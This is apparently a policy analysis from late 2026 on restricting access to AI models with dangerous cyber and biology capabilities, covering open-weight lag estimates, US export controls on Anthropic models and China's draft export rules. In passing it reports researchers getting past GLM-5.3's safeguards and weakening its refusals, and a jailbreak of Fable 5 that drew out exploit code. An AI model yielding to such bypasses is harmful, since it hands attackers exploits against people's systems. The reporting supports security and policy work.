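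Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also argue, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and that such control hinders beneficial uses. They recommend investing in societal adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. Markus Anderljung, the paper's senior author, and Julian Hazell had argued a year earlier that restrictions on capabilities would become increasingly necessary. The two positions are compatible because Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restriction.

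### Who bears the cost of a restriction

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against restrictions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, partly because the burden falls on companies whose tools someone might misuse and on everyone who would have used those tools well. They also expect the restrictions to grow, because limiting a few closed models achieves little while open-weight models are months behind. A government determined to stop a capability from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models too, and then access to capable hosted models.

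Advocates of wide release cite encryption as a historical example. The US government once applied export controls to encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually rolled back the controls, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The comparison is imperfect because encryption mainly protects its users, whereas a model that writes exploits is useful for both attack and defence.

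Fuzzers are a closer match. These programs feed other software unusual inputs until it crashes. Anyone can download them, and for years they have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that they became mainly defensive tools because defenders paid for much of their development and have deeper access to their own systems than outsiders do. But a skilled person is usually still needed to turn a crash into an attack, and the newest models can do that too. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful. When worms first spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a time, and 15-year-olds could take down major websites.

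UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* also lists several practical advantages of open weights. An organisation can run the model without sending data to the provider, adapt it to its own work, and rely on nobody changing or withdrawing it. The model may also be cheaper. One long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable, it cost $1.19.

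At these prices, a small security firm can afford a capable model. But even when weights are published, a large AI company keeps an advantage, because it can run thousands of copies at once and use its strongest models internally before anyone else has them.

### Defences that do not depend on the model

Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. In cybersecurity, they want AI-assisted attack testing for schools, hospitals and power grids that cannot currently defend themselves well. They also want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products. Toner would add plans for recovering from major attacks and a large programme to train infrastructure operators. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* predicts that the result will look more like fraud prevention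 than arms control, with organisations continually hardening and monitoring their systems.

Anderljung and Hazell also prefer resilience measures where they work. The dispute is largely about whether those measures will be ready in time. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little so far. They explain that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and private bodies, while a restriction needs only an order to a few companies. The lack of progress weakens their case somewhat, because a defence that governments fail to build protects nobody. They reply that restriction without resilience is worse still, since a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could make the restriction ineffective before anyone has prepared.

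### How far behind open-weight models are

How long a restriction lasts depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months, so the general gap shows no sign of closing.

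A four-month lag can still mean a large difference in ability. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag therefore depends considerably on how one matches the models. For example, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, still below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored the previous November.

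UK AISI measured cyber ability separately. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. The institute therefore puts the cyber lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

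It gives several caveats for this estimate. It tested models on only a few simulated networks, so the seven-month figure is the less reliable one. It did not tune its setup for the open-weight models, so they may be slightly better than they appeared. The results cover only cybersecurity and do not support conclusions about other abilities. They also do not predict how soon an open-weight model would match Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, both of which made unusually large jumps in April.

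A model that catches up with an older one can remain behind the strongest models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, concluded that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed US models.

### GLM-5.3 and the end of Mythos Preview's lead

Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 in August tested that last warning. Writing for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared the model with Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and concluded that models with similar abilities "have now arrived", five months after Project Glasswing began.

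The main comparison used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs web pages' code. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference could be due to chance. In one session with human researchers, GLM-5.3 also found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a visitor's computer.

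Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. After they edited the weights to weaken its refusals, the model could still do most of its normal work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that an open-weight rival is dangerous, but the same results also show that its own restriction delayed wide access to such capabilities by less than half a year.

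Other tests put GLM-5.3 further behind, or differ on how far:

- The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST, which houses CAISI, estimated a lag of around four months behind leading US systems.
- Epoch AI's cyber index puts the lag at 6 to 7 months, in an estimate from October.
- The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could finish 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model released in December 2025, about eight months earlier.

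In a separate assessment by Irregular, which used slightly different scenarios, GPT-6 Astra finished 9 of 10. So an open-weight model can match the best closed model from the spring and still be far behind the best one from the autumn.

GLM-5.3 may have done better in Irregular's test because it already knew the code. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, the model had drawn on code reconstructed from memory. Closed models do this too, so the effect on the lag between open and closed models is unclear, but an attacker targeting a company's private software would get less help from memory. *How far behind are open models* argues more broadly that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run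 them often use outside hosting services that may make open-weight models perform worse.

A lag of four to eight months therefore seems reasonable for most cyber abilities. A year is possible for an unusually large jump, but matching Mythos Preview at writing exploits took less than a year.

The lag behind the best closed model may matter less to an attacker than these comparisons suggest. CAISI and UK AISI compared Kimi K3, another open-weight model, with versions of US models that the public doesn't get, which had their system-level safeguards switched off. Kimi K3 helped with exploits and attacks without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. An attacker who can't get vetted access may get more use from a weaker model that always helps than from a stronger one that refuses.

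### How other developers catch up

Developers can catch up through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If followers relied heavily on this, restricting exploit-writing would also help slow their progress on it, because they would have few exploits to train on. The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind on exploits. That is plausible but speculative, since the model could also be weak at exploits because its developer has not trained it to write them.

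GLM-5.3 suggests that a trailing developer can come close to the leading models without copying them much. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and attributes all the gains to further training, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that the model practised finding flaws in controlled environments. Such practice requires vulnerable software, computing power and a way to check success, and Anthropic cannot withhold any of these. Z.ai says it moved from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in about two months.

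Closed competitors catch up even faster. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that within a month of Mythos Preview's announcement, GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview. One company's restriction therefore also depends on its direct rivals' decisions.

No cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release, as Epoch AI notes, and some people argue that this shows the fears were exaggerated. But most users got GPT-5.5 with safeguards, so GLM-5.3 is a better test, and its effects are not yet known. British victims reported a sharp rise in AI-assisted attacks in November, after GLM-5.3's release, but other new models had also come out by then.

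### Four months and twelve months compared

Project Glasswing's figures allow a rough estimate of how many flaws defenders can fix before others catch up. If each patch fixed one flaw, maintainers repaired about 7% of the flaws in six months, or about 1.2% of the remaining flaws each month. On the more generous assumption that all of the roughly 9,300 patches went to the 33,000 flaws rated high or critical, maintainers repaired 28% of those flaws in six months, or about 5.4% of the remaining ones each month.

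Suppose that a new model can find 1,000 flaws and its developer restricts it to defenders. Some months later, an open-weight model matches it.

| Share of remaining flaws repaired each month | Flaws left after 4 months | Flaws left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% (all flaws) | 953 | 865 |
| 5.4% (serious flaws, generous estimate) | 801 | 514 |

If the open-weight model arrives after 4 months, attackers still find at least 80% of the flaws. The critics are then largely right, because the restriction has changed little for attackers. It is worthwhile only if it also placed little burden on legitimate users. To halve the number of flaws in that time, maintainers would have to repair about 16% a month, three times the generous estimate.

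How much a 12-month restriction achieves depends on the repair rate. At 5.4% a month, nearly half the flaws are gone by the end and the restriction has made a real difference, but at 1.2%, 86% remain and it has achieved little. At the higher rate, waiting 12 months instead of 4 triples the time that other users go without the model, but removes only about two and a half times as many flaws.

The count probably understates the protection in one respect. Maintainers tend to repair the worst flaws first, and a fix to a widely used browser protects many more people than a fix to an obscure program, so the first 200 repairs could remove much more than a fifth of the danger.

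However, a published patch protects only those who install it. Open-source projects often publish the corrected code before the update reaches users, and anyone can compare it with the old code to find the flaw. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Anthropic's researchers had a smaller version of the model combine two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into an exploit. This cost $20.40 and took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human work.

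Once an open-weight model has this ability, attackers can learn from every repair where the flaw is, and users remain exposed until they install it. Defenders can use the months before such a model is available to shorten the wait for updates, which would help with later flaws as well as those the first model found.

### What a short delay is worth

Supporters of restriction can accept most of this and still want the delay. Fasano and colleagues describe Glasswing as giving trusted defenders a head start before malicious users had anything similar. On this view, a temporary restriction is enough as long as defenders act before it ends.

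Toner largely agrees. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the first sign that an ability is coming and its general availability. She would lengthen it by having companies keep their newest models private for a while and having researchers forecast dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that restricting access may help in the short run. The critics and the companies thus disagree less about a delay of a few months than their general arguments suggest. They disagree about restrictions with no planned end, and about how much to spend on keeping an ability scarce instead of preparing for its spread.

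Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks, giving selected security partners access while it tested the model. It then published the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Even at the generous repair rate, two weeks is enough to fix less than 3% of the flaws.

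Clément Delangue of Hugging Face argues that openness helps defenders because a system that stops one attack can help stop millions of others. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a reply from Papadatos, who thinks the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities. He says a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. That is a good reason for a delay, but it also suggests that a hospital may not be ready after four months.

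Defenders might make up for this by using the newest closed models against attackers who have older open ones. Toner thinks this can work to some extent. It suits a cloud company that can update all its machines at once much better than a water utility with equipment it can't switch off.

She also doubts that the buffer will always be long enough. Someone may find a technique that suddenly makes published models much better at hacking, and GLM-5.3 shows how much an existing base model can gain from further training. Several threats might also arrive within a few years, along with serious economic or political disruption, and she is pessimistic about how society would fare if that happened.

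### Delay and defence in biology

In biology, defenders can use a delay to make an attack harder to carry out and less deadly, but they cannot repair the flaw itself, because it is in the human body.

Much of this work concerns physical steps that a language model cannot perform. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker needs materials, access to specialised equipment and practical skills that written instructions don't fully convey. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the most familiar safeguard. Before making the DNA, the supplier compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who is buying it. Screening works equally well whether the buyer got the idea from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

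Screening has weaknesses too. A buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so nearly all suppliers have to take part. Comparing orders with known sequences may also miss a newly designed one. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest asking trusted experts to try to get dangerous materials with AI's help, which would show where such checks fail.

Other measures limit the damage if an attack succeeds. Toner's list includes stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, drugs that work against many viruses and factories that can scale up vaccine production quickly. Unlike a software patch, these protect against whole classes of threat, including natural outbreaks, but they take much longer. A government might tighten the rules on DNA orders within months, but it cannot develop a universal flu vaccine that fast. A four-month delay is therefore useful mainly for measures that are already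 well advanced.

Delaying wide availability has some value even if nobody uses the time to prepare. Suppose, with invented figures, that once an ability is widely available there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. A 4-month delay then avoids about 3,300 expected deaths, and a 12-month delay avoids 10,000. A full estimate would also have to subtract the deaths that result from slower medical research. That number may be small if the restriction covers only a few topics and approved laboratories keep their access, and much larger if it covers biology as a whole.

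How long a restriction would last in biology is also uncertain, and UK AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months may not apply. Epoch AI's general index suggests that open-weight models soon acquire most textbook knowledge, but specialist biology may depend on data that developers can filter out of training. One capable open-weight model trained without that filtering would end the restriction.

Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI's ability to help novices make known pathogens. She cited OpenAI's judgement that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices meaningfully. The later laboratory trial with novices found signs that models helped with specific tasks but no significant effect on overall success, so there may be more time than she feared. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that governments have made little use of the time they have had.

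## The case for government control over who gets access

One company's restriction does not bind its rivals, and OpenAI nearly matched Mythos Preview's hacking results within a month. A government can set a single rule for every developer in its territory and punish those who break it, which is the most practical argument for having governments, rather than companies, decide who gets access.

Intelligence agencies know more about attackers than any company does. Developers also have a financial interest in granting access, since they earn money from the customers they approve. The people who would suffer from an attack on a power grid have no say in those decisions.

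States have long restricted goods with both civilian and military uses. An article in Geopolitical Monitor compares advanced models to nuclear technology, where governments accept burdensome and sometimes unfair controls because a buyer can hide a military purpose behind a civilian one. Models are harder to track than nuclear material, which moves through a physical supply chain that inspectors can follow, because people can copy a model like any other file. AI also has far more users to monitor.

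The companies' own warnings have strengthened the case. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). A company that gives officials this impression can hardly expect them to let it alone decide who gets access. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objects to how the US government went about it in June 2026.

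### The executive order of 2 June

Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was a mild first step. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' cyber ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets them, and can choose those partners together with the government.

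A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Companies have found this kind of help hard to provide. A new clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

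Under one clause, the review scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Another clause rules out any right enforceable in court, so a customer whom the government leaves off a list of trusted partners cannot use the order to challenge the decision. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes how much administrative machinery it creates. Ten days after the order, the government used a different law to require what the order had left voluntary.

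### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few vetted defenders on 9 June. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence to give either model to any "foreign person" anywhere. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

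The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and 9to5Mac reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

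Anthropic was defending its own product, but others also doubted the government's case. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, said "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" thought the action had a factual basis. The administration did not publicly explain its reasons at the time, so it may have had evidence that outsiders never saw.

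Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind. Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about it on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). They understood that he had acted under a rule about foreign military intelligence, using an "is informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement by notifying a company directly. They asked whether he had skipped a legally required public notice process, whether other available models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked who could restore access, and on what criteria.

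### From approved customers to general release

On 26 June, both leading developers announced releases to customers the government had approved. OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol with about 20 customers. The government approved them one by one, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026).

OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that "this kind of government access process" should not become "the long-term default", because the process keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company agreed to it because it considered this the surest way to a wider release within weeks.

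The same day, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5, without a licence, to organisations named in an annex to his letter and to their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The annex covered more than 100 US institutions. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the government trusted a list of known organisations more than Fable's safeguards.

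Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after almost three weeks. The German broadcaster DW reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate with it on protocols for future models. Lutnick can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

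OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol generally available in July, after CAISI, the government's testing centre, evaluated it. According to Quartz (2026), the list of approved customers had gone beyond the voluntary review in Trump's order.

Since then, the Commerce Department has extended its controls on computing power. A rule it released in November requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres abroad that will give companies based in China, among others, remote access to large amounts of computing power (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). The rule may slow the training of rival models, but it does not restrict who may use American ones.

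### What a coarse rule removed

The directive was aimed at foreign nationals, but it took both models away from Americans too.

| Measure | Who lost access | Work affected |
|---|---|---|
| Directive as written | Foreign nationals everywhere | Everything done with Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| Directive in practice | Everyone | Everything done with either model |
| Partial return on 26 June | Everyone for Fable 5, and everyone outside the annex for Mythos 5 | Everything done with the model concerned |
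| New classifier on 1 July | Nobody | The reported bypass, plus some harmless coding and debugging |

Much of the damage came from using nationality to decide who was dangerous. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, which is a poor guide to intent anyway. If it could have, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a French hospital's security team lost access. The directive also cut off Mythos 5's users, whom Anthropic had already vetted as defenders.

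Anthropic eventually fixed the problem with a capability-level control. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and leaves the rest of the model available. The classifier also mistakenly refuses more ordinary programming requests, but that is a small drawback compared with losing the model entirely.

A shutdown can still be the right emergency measure. If someone finds a jailbreak that unlocks most of a model's hacking abilities, attackers can use it while the developer works on a fix. The decision to shut down a model should therefore depend on how serious the jailbreak is, and in June neither the industry nor the government had an agreed way to judge that.

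Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion, because people could already get the same help elsewhere. A technique that let beginners build working exploits for many kinds of software would score high on at least the first two. The companies benefit from scores that keep their products on sale, so a government would need to be able to check the scores.

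### China's draft export rules

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

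The draft treats two closely related cyber abilities differently. It would ban the export of AI that generates malicious code and changes it to avoid detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting AI that helps people find vulnerabilities would require only a licence, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The draft is much closer to a capability-level rule than the US directive was. But a single general model may have both abilities, and officials would then have to decide which rule applies.

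For large models, the draft's controls depend more on size and rank. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporting a model's weights and other core technology would require a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions: at least 10^26 calculations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten. No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and only four had reached the second. The ranking condition is vague because it could refer to performance, safety or even how often people use the model, and the draft does not name an organisation to do the ranking.

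Size is a poor measure of danger here. None of Z.ai's models has 2 trillion parameters, so the size condition would not have covered GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

How a model reaches foreign users also matters. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the Commerce Ministry's explanation of how the draft would treat licensed technology:

| Route to foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
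|---|---|
| The developer's website, app or programming interface | Outside the rules |
| Technology already public through open-source release or papers | Outside the rules |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
| The developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Other installations abroad, such as a customer's servers | Ordinary export licence |

A foreign user could therefore send requests to a powerful Chinese model without an export licence. The draft mainly controls who receives the technology and leaves the developer to prevent misuse of a hosted model.

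The Commerce Ministry says it wants to keep dangerous tools from malicious groups and ensure AI remains under human control. But the same notice restricts advanced solar-panel manufacturing, and ChinaTalk reads the large-model rules as primarily protecting intellectual property. Governments can have commercial reasons for restricting access too, and appealing to national security makes those reasons harder to examine.

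### Chinese developers hold back some abilities

Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that Chinese companies have become more cautious. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest Qwen model without the weights.

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the draft had some influence. Chinese officials had been signalling concern in other ways, and according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers had recently used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Alibaba may also earn more by selling access to a model than by giving away the weights. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a point where they could do real harm.

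Ding and Anderson give no test results for the reduced models, so it is hard to judge how much ability Tencent and Moonshot removed or how easily someone could restore it. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told them that leaving offensive material out of training is a good compromise but cannot eliminate the risk.

The proposed bans and licences were not yet in force in early December. The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the changes a proposal on 3 December. However, one part has applied since 16 October, requiring companies to register exports of any listed technology with the Commerce Ministry beforehand, although Akin notes that it remains unsettled which activities count.

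### Who counts as a trusted user

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the Trump administration was deciding company by company who got the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Her complaint also partly applies to Anthropic and OpenAI. They publish the terms of their access tiers, but they also decide who meets them, and rejected applicants cannot appeal to an independent body.

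*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are good reasons to give users different levels of access. It focuses mainly on who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what rejected users can do about it. It contrasts the classified US threshold with the EU's AI Act, which gives the EU's AI Office published legal powers to demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. Those powers don't extend to deciding who gets access, but they show that a government can inspect advanced AI under public rules.

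Secrecy is easier to justify for the NSA's test questions and its intelligence on attackers than for the criteria for approving a hospital or a security firm. Developers could train models to do well or badly on published questions, and the NSA might lose its source if it published everything it knew about an attacker. Neither reason applies to the approval criteria. A legislature could require applicants to show that their work needs the capability, that they have permission to test the systems concerned, and that they can protect their accounts. The developer or an agency could then apply those criteria, and someone else could hear appeals.

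Speed matters as much as fairness in an appeal because open-weight models catch up within months. An appeal that takes half a year could be worthless even if the applicant wins. An appeal body would have to decide within weeks, and some of its members would need clearance to see secret evidence. For emergencies like the one the government thought it faced in June, a law could let officials act at once but make the order lapse after a week or two unless they give a reviewer their reasons.

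Formal rules would protect developers too. RUSI warns that without a common standard, each company negotiates with the government alone and has little power to refuse. OpenAI publicly disagreed with the list of approved customers but accepted it, and Anthropic made its commitments while its best models were offline. Some companies may not want to refuse, because being a trusted partner can help them win government contracts. Anthropic now wants strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers, which would also prevent a rival from gaining customers during a shutdown like Fable's.

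### Allied and poorer countries

Foreign users lost access to the models even though they had no part in the June decisions. The first approved list for Mythos 5 covered US institutions, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners when Fable 5 returned. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the suspension weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the suspension as a warning against relying too much on American technology, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*.

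Some governments and companies are trying to build alternatives. A group that includes the arms manufacturer BAE Systems plans to develop a "fully sovereign" British frontier model, and the European Commission has proposed measures to expand Europe's AI infrastructure. RUSI doubts that such efforts will bring full independence. The Commerce Department cut off access in an evening, whereas these efforts will take years even if they succeed.

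Poorer countries have fewer options, and RUSI expects US restrictions to push them towards open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. Singapore, though rich, already builds its national programme on Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. Copies that users have already downloaded cannot be withdrawn, but China's draft export controls make future releases less certain. Shivam (2026) makes this point about Indian businesses in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. China's Commerce Ministry promises easier terms for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so access to Chinese models may come to depend on diplomatic ties too.

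These countries also get some benefit from restrictions. Many have weakly defended hospitals and utilities, so delaying attackers' access to a dangerous ability may help them more than it helps a rich country, provided they can use the time. They also benefit when American companies repair widely used software, but to protect their own networks they need a capable model or a security firm that has one. The US order asks agencies to help rural hospitals and local utilities get such tools, but neither it nor the June approvals set up anything similar for a hospital in Kenya.

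## Whether a dangerous capability can be separated from useful ones

China's draft export rules treat generating malicious code and finding software flaws as two technologies, but a model may learn both from the same text. Researchers call two abilities entangled when they share so much of a model that removing one damages the other. A developer that removes a dangerous ability entangled with a useful one makes the model worse for ordinary users. Removing only part of the dangerous ability does less damage but leaves some of the danger.

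Even in children's stories, special topics are slightly entangled with general ones, so the GRAM setting that removed the special topics most thoroughly also had the weakest general performance. When Roland and colleagues never let text on the special topics change the shared core, the compute ratio was 0.69 on removed topics and 0.90 on general ones. When they always let it do so, the ratios were 0.89 and 0.97.

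Real dual-use text may have a similar effect. In one test, a model whose filter caught all the dual-use text reached 0.92 on general text, while one whose filter caught only half reached 0.99. Roland and colleagues think the specialist text taught the second model something generally useful. In their main experiment, however, the filtered models averaged 0.99 on general text, so filtering does not consistently lower general performance.

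### Facts and skills

Some dangerous knowledge consists of facts. WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related knowledge, includes a question about which mutations appeared when researchers studied the airborne spread of H5N1 bird flu in mammals. Even a model that is good at biology cannot answer it without having been trained on one of a few papers, and a developer that leaves those papers out of the training data loses little else.

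O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on biology because the facts are precise and come from a small part of the training data. Filtering has worked less well on tendencies, such as a willingness to write abuse, which a model can learn without seeing any particular document. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text.

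Finding a flaw in code is a skill that draws on a wide range of text. Suppose a program reserves space for a 64-character name and copies in whatever the user types without checking the length. A longer name overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which may let an attacker take control of the machine. To notice this, a model has to follow the name through the code, track the size of the space, and work out what happens when a user does something the programmer did not expect. Ordinary debugging requires all of this too. Almost every explanation of a bug teaches part of the skill, so filtering out a small set of documents would not remove it.

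The division between the two fields is only partial, because both involve facts and skills. Cybersecurity includes many facts, such as the details of published flaws and known ways around a particular protection, and removing them from a model might slow an attacker down. In biology, a model that lost its knowledge of viruses would still keep much of its skill at tasks such as working out why an experiment failed.

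### Where Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from

According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack, and the ability followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. The first claim is safer to rely on, because a large collection of programming exercises could easily include some security problems even if nobody meant to teach hacking. Both claims depend on Anthropic's own account.

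Other evidence fits that account. Sceptics of the alarm over Mythos Preview point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is on par with it on a range of cyber benchmarks, as Epoch AI notes. Two companies reached a similar level in the same month, which is easier to explain by general improvements in programming ability than by one company's special training data. Both companies could still have taught security deliberately.

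Deliberate training also matters, since Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking partly by training it to find flaws. Leaving out such training will probably make a model worse at hacking. But if Anthropic's account is right, Mythos Preview reached a dangerous level without it, so leaving it out is not enough to prevent a dangerous capability.

Bloomberg's account of the models whose capabilities Tencent and Moonshot reduced before release gives no test results. Each model's scores on exploit-writing and ordinary programming, before and after the reduction, would help show how much it affected useful abilities. If programming barely suffered, that would be the best evidence so far that a developer can separate the two.

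### Supplying the missing knowledge in a prompt

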